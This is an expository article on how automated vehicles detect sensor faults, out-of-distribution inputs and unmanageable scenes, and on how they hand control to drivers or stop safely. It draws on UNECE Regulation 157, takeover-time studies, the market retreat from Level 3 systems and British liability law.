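Comparing sensors catches more of these faults. If the camera shows a clear road but the radar shows a vehicle ahead, at least one of them is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. A third sensor can identify the faulty one only if it is working correctly. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that treats the radar as fault-free and uses it to check the camera and lidar, so it could not diagnose a radar fault.

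Many vehicles also fuse their sensors' data and give less weight to a source that has degraded. This keeps the vehicle driving, but Possenti and colleagues point out that it masks the fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The vehicle may then continue with less redundancy than its designers intended. Gradual calibration drift is especially difficult to handle, because the sensors' estimates of where objects are slowly diverge while the system keeps working.

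Combined faults can fail to trigger detection thresholds. Condensation in a cracked lens scatters light in changing patterns, and an unbalanced lidar scanner in fog produces shifting blind spots that resemble ordinary variation in the scene. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from known single faults and did not measure how often real monitors miss them.

Duplicate sensors do not protect against a problem that affects them all, such as low sun shining into two identical cameras. Kröger and Brettin draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where extremely reliable safety systems need both extra backup equipment and a variety of designs.

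### Monitoring the limits of the ODD

Even a vehicle with perfect sensors can leave the conditions it was built for, known as its operational design domain (ODD). *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out how to argue that an automated truck handles this safely on trips between freight hubs. The truck must classify the current conditions correctly, compare them with the permitted ones, recognise a mismatch as an ODD exit and carry out its minimal-risk manoeuvre. A mistake at any step makes the whole process fail. Preventing ODD exits remains a main aim of development, but some are inevitable on open roads.

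This kind of monitor works well for conditions that engineers can define and the vehicle can measure. It can act early by reducing speed as visibility falls towards the permitted minimum. But it cannot check whether the vehicle's learned software can handle every situation within the permitted limits.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may never have learned the sign because only a few training images contained it. The detector may also have failed to learn another European sign because of how its developers tuned the training. An ODD monitor would not flag either European sign.

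### Uncertainty estimates

Perception software usually attaches a confidence score to each object it reports. The scores are calibrated if they match the results, so that about 80% of the detections with 80% confidence are correct. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measure the mismatch by sorting detections into 25 bands of confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ *w* × |*s* − *π*|

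For each band, *s* is the average confidence, *π* is the share of its detections that were correct, and *w* is the band's share of all detections. The tests covered a camera-based and a lidar-based detector, first on recorded city driving and then on the same recordings with simulated bad weather and sensor corruption.

| Calibration error | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
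|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Standard correction | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Correction that allows for unfamiliarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The uncorrected detectors were overconfident. The standard correction, which adjusts scores separately for each class of object, worked well on normal data, but its error more than doubled when conditions worsened. Beemelmanns and colleagues' correction also adjusts each score according to how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of objects it detected correctly in training. The improvement was small on corrupted data but larger when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

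Two popular ways of estimating uncertainty did no better than using the unadjusted scores. One combines six separately trained networks, and the other runs a single network six times with random parts switched off. Both have to merge several sets of detections, and in crowded scenes this tended to lump neighbouring objects together.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores cover only the objects that the detector reports. If it misses a pedestrian completely, there is no low score to trigger the fallback.

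### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether the input resembles the software's training data. A typical monitor measures how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, or estimates how probable such an image would be. It can flag a strange scene even if the detector assigns high confidence to every object in it, so it offers some protection against events that the designers overlooked.

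A vehicle may drive perfectly well past something it has never seen, so Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Assuming that something is safe because it looks familiar is more dangerous. A new object can share its texture and shape with familiar ones and still require a different response, and detectors are worst at these cases. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences also tends to make it react to harmless noise.

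Some hazards involve familiar objects. A stop sign printed on a billboard looks like a real stop sign, and a fire hose full of water lying across a lane looks like flat debris. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) describes a monitor meant to catch such mistakes with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. The model uses 2.5 seconds of video to determine whether a sensible driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor compares that answer with what the vehicle did.

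On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% when the same model judged the video directly. It also wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate actions, compared with 7%. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to real hazards, which are the mistakes that most need a fallback.

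The median delay in that variant was 47 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, used a smaller model and reduced the time for each judgement to about half a second, partly by compressing the model. That is fast enough to check the scene once or twice a second. But one compression method left the model catching only 10.6% of anomalies, so engineers need to retest a monitor after making it faster.

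### Checking predictions against what happened

An ADS constantly predicts where other road users will go, and moments later it can see where they went. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the prediction errors as a warning signal. They start from an established statistical method that keeps a running score:

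*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + ln[*g*(*e*) / *f*(*e*)])

Here *e* is the latest prediction error, *f* gives the probability of such an error in familiar traffic, and *g* gives its probability in unfamiliar traffic. An error twice as likely in unfamiliar traffic as in familiar traffic adds 0.69 to the score, while one more likely in familiar traffic lowers it. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. This resembles the model of human drivers in which surprise accumulates until the driver responds.

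Prediction errors also rise in ordinary busy traffic. Guo and Su found that the errors switch between a low and a high level. The high level accounted for 6 to 19% of errors on highways and 23 to 42% in cities, depending on the data and the prediction software. A fixed threshold low enough for a quiet highway would raise constant alarms in city traffic, so their monitor estimates the current error level and adjusts the threshold.

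In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) also look at how each error follows from the one before. They tested this on recorded traffic after shifting the vehicles' paths by half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. When they set the monitor to catch 95% of the altered cases, it also flagged 24% of the unaltered ones on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In their analysis, the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the upper limit on the detection delay grows in proportion to it.

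This monitor can catch what Guo and Su call silent failures, in which the predictions look plausible and the reported uncertainty stays low even though accuracy has collapsed. It cannot warn before the first prediction has failed, and it gets no information about obstacles the vehicle has not detected. It can also miss cases where the vehicle predicts correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre.

Poor driving decisions can account for most crashes. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a system that learns to drive directly from sensor data had detected the other road user before 95.9% of the simulated collisions examined. A monitor that checked only detection would have raised no alarm in nearly all of these collisions.

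### Human and machine surprise

People can notice that something is odd before they know what it is. If the cars ahead were turning round and people on the pavement were staring upwards, many drivers would slow down before they saw the fallen power line. An ADS might detect every car and person with high confidence and predict their movements correctly, so that none of its monitors raised an alarm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a report from California of automated vehicles driving through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The paper explains that human drivers use uniforms, gestures, flashing lights, barricades and eye contact to work out that the normal rules no longer apply.

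*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows that a learned system can be confidently wrong. The study tested seven driving models on pairs of simulated routes that differed in only one respect, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rate was 22.8% lower on average on the unfamiliar routes. The four strongest models did worst when they needed to do something unusual, such as wait behind a complete blockage, and tended to keep following the lane.

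In one scenario a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. One model had a lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever picture is on it, but still did not react. When trucks or hay bales blocked the road, another model did badly although the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. In one test a model correctly detected a vehicle in its path and still planned to drive at full speed. The information was available, but the models had not learned to stop when the road was blocked.

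The routes were passable, since a rule-based program with full knowledge of the scene succeeded on 95% of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads, and a commercial vehicle may have separate safeguards that these research models lack. Human surprise is unreliable too, since a tired driver can look straight at a hazard and miss it. But an uneasy driver can slow down without knowing what is wrong, whereas an ADS does so only if its designers have programmed it to respond to a measurable sign of trouble.

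### The false-alarm problem

Making all these monitors more sensitive and stopping the vehicle at every alarm would not work, because most of the stops would be needless. In an invented example, a fleet drives 1,000,000 miles a day and meets a scene it cannot manage every 100,000 miles, or ten times a day. Its monitor catches 99% of these scenes and raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. The fleet then makes about 1,000 needless stops a day and ten needed ones, so only about 1% of the alarms are genuine. It also misses one unmanageable scene every ten days.

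| Miles between false alarms (invented) | Needless stops per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

If the system caught 99.9% of unmanageable scenes instead of 99%, it would catch one more roughly every 11 days but make just as many needless stops. For most alarms to be genuine, false alarms would have to be rarer than unmanageable scenes.

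Even one false alarm per 1,000 miles is a demanding target. If a car averages 25 mph, it takes 40 hours to drive that far. A monitor that checks the scene twice a second makes 288,000 judgements in that time, so its false-positive rate must be about 0.0003%. Guo and Su's rates of 24 to 39% are far higher, though not directly comparable, because they come from test data and a setting chosen to catch nearly everything, and because consecutive judgements on the road are not independent.

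With 1,000 needless stops for every 9.9 needed ones, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if driving on through an unmanageable scene does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. That may well be true on a quiet street at 30 km/h, but it is much less certain in a motorway lane, where a needless stop can itself cause a serious crash.

### Slowing down, asking for help and stopping

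The usual solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The vehicle slows down after a weak alarm, requests help if the doubt continues, and stops if the doubt still remains or the danger is clear. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research on such responses and concludes that designers should not treat a vehicle with a fault as simply working or not working. Kröger and Brettin describe how such a vehicle can keep driving within a restricted version of its ODD, and how a vehicle in rare conditions such as frost can switch to a more limited way of driving, for example at lower speed.

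Slowing down gives the monitors more time. A car travelling at 40 mph reaches an unclear object 60 metres ahead in 3.4 seconds, long enough for six checks at two per second. At 20 mph it has 6.7 seconds and 13 checks, and it needs a quarter of the distance to stop. The extra time also makes it possible to use a slower but more capable system. Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, which first compares the current situation with past experience and, if the situation is unfamiliar, uses a large language model to choose the best fallback.

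A graded response can clear false alarms, but it can also dismiss genuine ones. Suppose that in the invented fleet, slowing down and looking again clears 90% of the false alarms, and asking a remote assistant (a distant person who advises the ADS) clears 90% of the rest, but each step wrongly dismisses 2% of the genuine alarms.

| Stage (invented numbers) | False alarms left per day | Genuine alarms left per day |
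|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| The vehicle slows and looks again | 100 | 9.7 |
| A remote assistant answers | 10 | 9.5 |

Needless stops fall from 1,000 a day to ten, but the fleet now drives on through a scene it cannot handle about once every two days, up from once every ten. Each day, the fleet also makes 1,000 needless slowdowns, which could cause rear-end crashes if they are abrupt, and its assistants must answer about 110 calls. The calculation assumes that the second look can correct the first. If both depend on the same faulty sensor or have the same gap in training, they will often make the same mistake.

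A graded response is not always enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi slowed down on a Texas road with a 40 mph limit, then drove into floodwater too deep to cross. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the American road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026).

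The vehicle had therefore recognised a possible hazard and begun to respond. Slowing down would have helped if it had led to a stop or a different route, but alone it only delayed the car's entry into the water. Waymo told NHTSA that, as an interim remedy, it had used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the approved operating conditions, so fewer vehicles would have to assess a flooded lane as they reached it. The interim remedy did not establish when a vehicle that has slowed for water should stop, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

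## Deciding whether to hand control back to a person

A Level 3 car that detects trouble can issue a takeover request to the person in the driver's seat, which a driverless taxi cannot do. The car may not have to stop if that person takes over well, but if they take over badly or not at all, it has used up several seconds and a long stretch of road. Whether the request is worth making depends on how far ahead the system detects the problem and how long the person needs to take over.

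### The takeover sequence in Regulation No. 157

UNECE distinguishes planned events, which the system knows about in advance, from unplanned ones, which are likely at some point but which the system cannot foresee on a particular trip. For a planned event, such as reaching the exit where the driver will leave the motorway, the system must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if the driver never responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects one of these events or any failure that prevents it from meeting the rules.

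If the driver does nothing, the sequence runs like this:

| Time since the request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or vibration; shuts off films and other distractions on the car's own screens; keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
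| Standstill | Switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on and does not move again without manual input |

During the request, the system may slow the car but must not stop it unless necessary, for example because something is blocking the lane. Manufacturers can allow longer than the ten-second minimum. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once and the braking may be harder. After such a stop, the driver must restart the car before switching the system back on.

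The system must also check throughout the drive that the driver can respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it detects fewer, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning, followed by a takeover request after 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could go 30 seconds without a warning, 15 seconds with one and ten more with a takeover request before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds.

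Touching the wheel does not count as taking over. Once a request is running, the driver can switch the system off in any of these ways:

- using the off switch, which must resist accidental presses, while in control of the steering
- steering firmly enough to override the system
- braking or accelerating while holding the wheel
- taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive

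UNECE considers a driver attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if their head movements show that they are attending mainly to the driving. Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch to Level 2 assistance by itself, because this could leave the driver unsure whether they or the car is steering. It may only reduce its steering support gradually, and its emergency systems stay on.

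Later amendments do not appear to have changed these times. GlobalAutoRegs summarises four supplements that UNECE adopted up to June 2025, on matters such as lane changes, data recording and electromagnetic interference. It also reports that a British proposal of May 2026 would change "override" to "deactivate" and require manufacturers to report critical incidents.

### How long people take

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the system can no longer cope or would collide. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared budgets of five and seven seconds. In a BMW driving simulator, 32 of the company's employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automated system was flawless and needed no watching unless it issued a request. After about 14 minutes,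 the car ahead swerved away, revealing a crash in their lane, and the request sounded at the same moment. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A second group drove the same road manually, without a warning.

| Average | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, after a takeover | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
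| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' notice instead of five used part of the extra time to decide and part to manoeuvre. They still drove roughly, reaching about twice the acceleration of manual drivers who had only five seconds, which brought their tyres closer to losing grip. Among the drivers who took over with five seconds' notice, three stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both takeover groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

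The drivers were young, averaging 28 years old, and the analysis covered only 28 takeovers and 13 manual drives. The variation in how quickly drivers steered matters most for design. With a seven-second budget, the standard deviation of the steering time was 1.33 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would start to steer after 6.3 seconds, with 0.7 seconds left. Many drivers braked first, which would have given them more time.

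Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. In a simulator set to 70 mph, 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper, and received requests to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the quickest response and about 800 metres during the slowest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

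Takeover times reflect drivers' willingness as well as their ability. Someone who takes 25 seconds to put down a newspaper on an empty road might do it in three if a crash lay ahead. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which median takeover times were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. Eriksson warned against using emergency studies to set the notice for routine handovers. If drivers get seven seconds' notice at every motorway exit, some will brake harshly or change lanes suddenly, creating danger where there was none.

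The broadest comparison, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), analysed mean takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. The mean and standard deviation of takeover times rose together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times less predictable.

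Owners may take over more slowly than volunteers because they get less practice. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go weeks without an unexpected one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and that averages don't show the slow individuals who are most likely to crash. The meta-analysis also measured only how soon people took over, not how well they did it.

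More recent work has moved away from looking for one correct time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. Mean takeover times in one set of 520 cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, but some studies found that it left drivers with poor awareness of the road or was too short for most of them in real takeovers. If the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

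Liang and colleagues propose a budget that adapts to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre. In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets exceeded the average takeover time by an average of six seconds. If the system expected a driver to need four seconds, it would therefore allow ten. This average combines experiments with different speeds, drivers and hazards, so it is only a starting point.

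The car must also predict the takeover time before it issues the request. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict it from pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover, using 108 valid simulator trials from 27 people. Even a perfect prediction would help only if the car had time to act on it. If a driver watching a film is likely to respond slowly, the car can warn them earlier about a motorway exit, but it cannot detect a fallen load any sooner.

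For planned events, the car can give long notice. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, allowed people to sleep at the wheel. The car raised the seat back, announced that it would switch off in 30 seconds, and stopped when the time ran out. A car at 130 km/h travels almost 1.1 kilometres in 30 seconds.

### Taking the wheel and regaining control

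Drivers regain control in stages. In a 2014 experiment with the same five- and seven-second budgets, Gold and Bengler found that drivers looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds on average, and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. Drivers deliberately brake or steer later, and then still have to deal with the hazard and settle back into steady driving.

Studies that measure takeover time to different points can reach very different conclusions about the same driver. *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, gave drivers eight seconds to regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. A driver could push the button without having looked in a mirror. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure the time to the first conscious input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of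 the way. This definition excludes a hand resting on the wheel but would still include a panicked swerve.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses the term stabilisation for the last stage, in which the driver resolves the situation and adapts to driving manually again. It cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. Studies by Butmee and colleagues and by Pipkorn and colleagues found cases where drivers had almost no chance of stabilising the car, and recommended that in those cases the vehicle stop automatically without asking the driver to take over.

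Regulation No. 157 partly deals with this problem by requiring attention as well as a grip on the wheel. But a camera can confirm only where the driver is looking. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers Level 2 systems, states that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether someone has mentally disengaged. Level 3 cars have the same limitation, and it matters more when the driver is about to take over from the system. Someone who looks up from an email and grips the wheel can meet the test within two seconds, before noticing a motorcycle passing on the left, and the car then switches off the system that had detected it.

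### What ten seconds cost at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car travels 524 metres during the ten-second request and the stop if it does not slow down early. UNECE also sets a minimum detection distance for the car's forward sensors, and this distance rises with the maximum speed.

| Speed | Ten-second request | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
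| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

At each of these speeds, the car travels about four times the minimum sensor range during the whole sequence. UNECE deliberately based the range on braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react. The minimum range is therefore long enough for the car to stop by itself, but too short for it to hand control back to a person first.

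An obstacle at the edge of the sensors' 150-metre range is 4.2 seconds away if the car does not slow down. That is barely enough time for the request to escalate, and less than the shorter of Gold and colleagues' two time budgets, under which drivers already made harsh manoeuvres with poor checks. If the car slows by 1 m/s every second during the ten-second request, the total distance falls from 524 to 396 metres, which is still more than twice the sensor range.

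A handover can therefore work only if the system learns of the event from a source other than its forward sensors, or if the car can keep driving safely while it waits for the person to take over.

| Event | Warning the system has | Use of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Kilometres, from the map | Good: a minute's notice is 2.2 km |
| Roadworks or fog | Kilometres if traffic or weather data report it; otherwise sensor range | Good with early data; without it, the car must slow down first |
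| One failed sensor | None, but the other sensors still work | Reasonable if they can support the whole sequence |
| Stopped car or fallen load | About 150 m | None until the car has braked |
| Severe failure | None | A bonus if the driver reacts, but the stop cannot depend on it |

UNECE's rules already largely follow this division. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help. Once the car has stopped, the person can take as long as they like to look around and then steer past the obstruction, using judgement that the system lacks. Following traffic could hit the stationary car in the meantime.

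### The dispute over Level 3

The case for Level 3 starts with events that give plenty of warning. An awake, rested driver who has a minute to put away a laptop and look around is much better prepared to take over than the volunteers who had five seconds. That driver can leave the motorway or follow a police officer's hand signals, while an automated system without a human would have to stop or wait for remote help. Supporters can also point out that the rules do not rely on the driver in an emergency, since the system must brake for obstacles by itself and stop the car if nobody responds.

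Critics answer that people are poor standbys. In her classic 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the cases it cannot handle, after depriving them of practice and an up-to-date picture of what is going on. A Level 3 driver is in this position, and becomes less prepared as the system improves and needs them less often. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* adds that the car has to keep driving safely for several seconds in conditions its system has just flagged as doubtful. It quotes one expert's verdict that the "juice isn't worth the squeeze".

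The critics also argue that manufacturers face a dilemma. A car hardly needs a standby driver if its automatic stop is safe enough when nobody responds. Otherwise, safety depends on a person who may take 25 seconds to respond.

Rare stops can be tolerable even if routine stops would not be, which makes the dilemma less severe than it looks. Suppose that drivers answer 950 of every 1,000 requests (an invented figure). The fleet then makes 50 stops instead of 1,000. The requests reduce harm as long as an average takeover does less harm than an average stop, after allowing for the risk of driving on for ten seconds. This is very likely when drivers get a minute's notice before an exit, but Gold and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt it when they get five seconds' notice of a crash ahead.

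The evidence supports using a standby driver for planned events and slow-developing problems, but the critics are right that it does not for sudden ones. Nobody has yet shown how ordinary owners respond to a rare request to take over after months of uneventful automated driving, since nearly all the evidence comes from volunteers who expected to be tested.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers have largely withdrawn from Level 3 for commercial reasons. Mercedes-Benz won approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021 and offered it in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h under set conditions. The American version, launched in 2023, worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada. Owners paid for the hardware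 and then $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class early in 2026 and later out of the revised EQS, the only other model that had offered it.

| Car | Level 3 speed limit | Position in late 2026 | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS, Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Not offered on the revised models | Weak demand, high production costs, narrow conditions of use |
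| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS, United States | 40 mph | Not offered on the revised S-Class | The same, plus the end of a contract with the lidar supplier Luminar |
| BMW 7 Series | Not stated in the reports of its withdrawal | Dropped | Costly sensors and computers, approval costs, few buyers |

Drive Pilot had been the only Level 3 system available to American drivers, so its removal meant that no new car in the United States could be bought with one. In Europe, Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew the feature from the flagship models that had introduced it. China has moved more slowly towards private sales. In December 2025 its industry ministry allowed Level 3 models from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand onto designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing, but only in a pilot run by approved companies.

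Mercedes-Benz did not list failed takeovers among its reasons, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether handovers are safe. The two are still connected, because the low speed that made Drive Pilot less useful also made the handover much easier. The full takeover sequence needs 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide by the Dutch vehicle authority, calls the original 60 km/h version of the technology primarily a traffic-jam assistant. Customers seem to have seen it the same way, and did not want to pay thousands for it.

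Reports differ on whether Mercedes-Benz will return to Level 3. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had been too early, and Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that it plans to skip Level 3 and work towards Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in its production cars until after 2030. Auto.cz describes a postponement. It reports that the company has announced a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, that its head of driver assistance said in June it was not giving up on Level 3, and that Burzer said in October such a system could arrive in the coming years. The June and October statements make a postponement more likely, but the company has given no launch date.

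For now, Mercedes-Benz is selling Level 2. Its new system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with sales starting in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027, according to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. Drivers must be ready to take over at all times and have no right to ten seconds' notice when the system reaches its limits. Fleetpoint says that such systems avoid the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged, but this works only if the driver stays engaged. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested real cars with Level 2 systems and found that two cars that were about to leave their lane issued a takeover request only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. A driver who waited for the warning would have reacted too late,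 so the driver had to be attentive enough to start correcting the steering without it.

### Who is liable after a missed request

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible to the regulator for how the car behaves. When the car issues a takeover request, the immunity lasts for a set transition period. A user who has not taken control by the end of that period loses the immunity, even if the car is still driving itself.

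The Act builds on recommendations that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (2022), in *Automated Vehicles: joint report*, made after three rounds of consultation. Suppose a car issues a request with a ten-second transition period while the user is watching a film on the car's screen:

- If the car hits another vehicle after six seconds, the user is still immune, and any investigation will concern the car and the company behind it.
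- If the user ignores the request and the car causes a crash after 14 seconds, while braking to a stop in its lane, a prosecutor can treat the user as the driver. The prosecutor must still prove an offence such as careless driving.
- If the user takes the wheel after eight seconds and crashes a second later because the car had left them too little room, they were driving. The Law Commissions recommended a specific defence for drivers who face a problem that the automated system created.

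The user also keeps duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as insuring the car, keeping it roadworthy and making sure children wear seat belts. The Law Commissions treated medical emergencies separately because someone who has collapsed cannot answer a request.

They also concluded that a user should not have to respond to anything unless the car has issued a request. SAE International, by contrast, expects a Level 3 user to react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, and German law expects drivers to take over when obvious circumstances require it. The British approach is easier on someone who has legally stopped watching the road, but it relies more on the car to detect its own faults, because a fault it misses will not trigger a request.

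Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Someone injured in the six-second or the 14-second crash should therefore not have to wait for a court to decide whether the user or the car was to blame.

That decision will depend heavily on the car's records. UNECE requires a Level 3 car to log each takeover request and its cause, each time the driver switches the system off and how, and the start of each minimal-risk manoeuvre. The timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is enough to tell the six-second crash from the 14-second one but might not show whether a crash happened just before or just after the transition period ended. British courts have not yet faced the question because the Act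 is not fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it expected that to happen in the second half of 2027.

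## Keeping a safe stop available at every moment

A driver may not respond to a takeover request, and a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. In either case, the car must stop itself after something has failed, so it must already have backup hardware and a path to a stop that it has checked against the surrounding traffic.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) treat functional safety and nominal safety as separate problems. Functional safety concerns broken hardware and software bugs, while nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything is working. A car with flawless backups can still crash if its planning software produces a dangerous path.

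### Spare brakes, steering, power and computers

In its safety report, Waymo (2020) described the backups in its driverless Chrysler minivans.

| Part | Backup in the 2020 design | What the car could still do after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | A full second braking system | Stop with either system |
| Steering | A second motor, with its own controller and power supply | Steer with either motor |
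| Power | Two independent sources | Keep the critical driving functions running |
| Wiring | Control messages duplicated on separate data networks | Pull over |
| Motion sensing | Two inertial units that cross-check each other | Track its own movement with either unit |
| Computing | A second computer, always running | Come to a safe stop |
| Collision avoidance | Independent systems watching ahead and behind | Slow or stop for an object that the main system missed |

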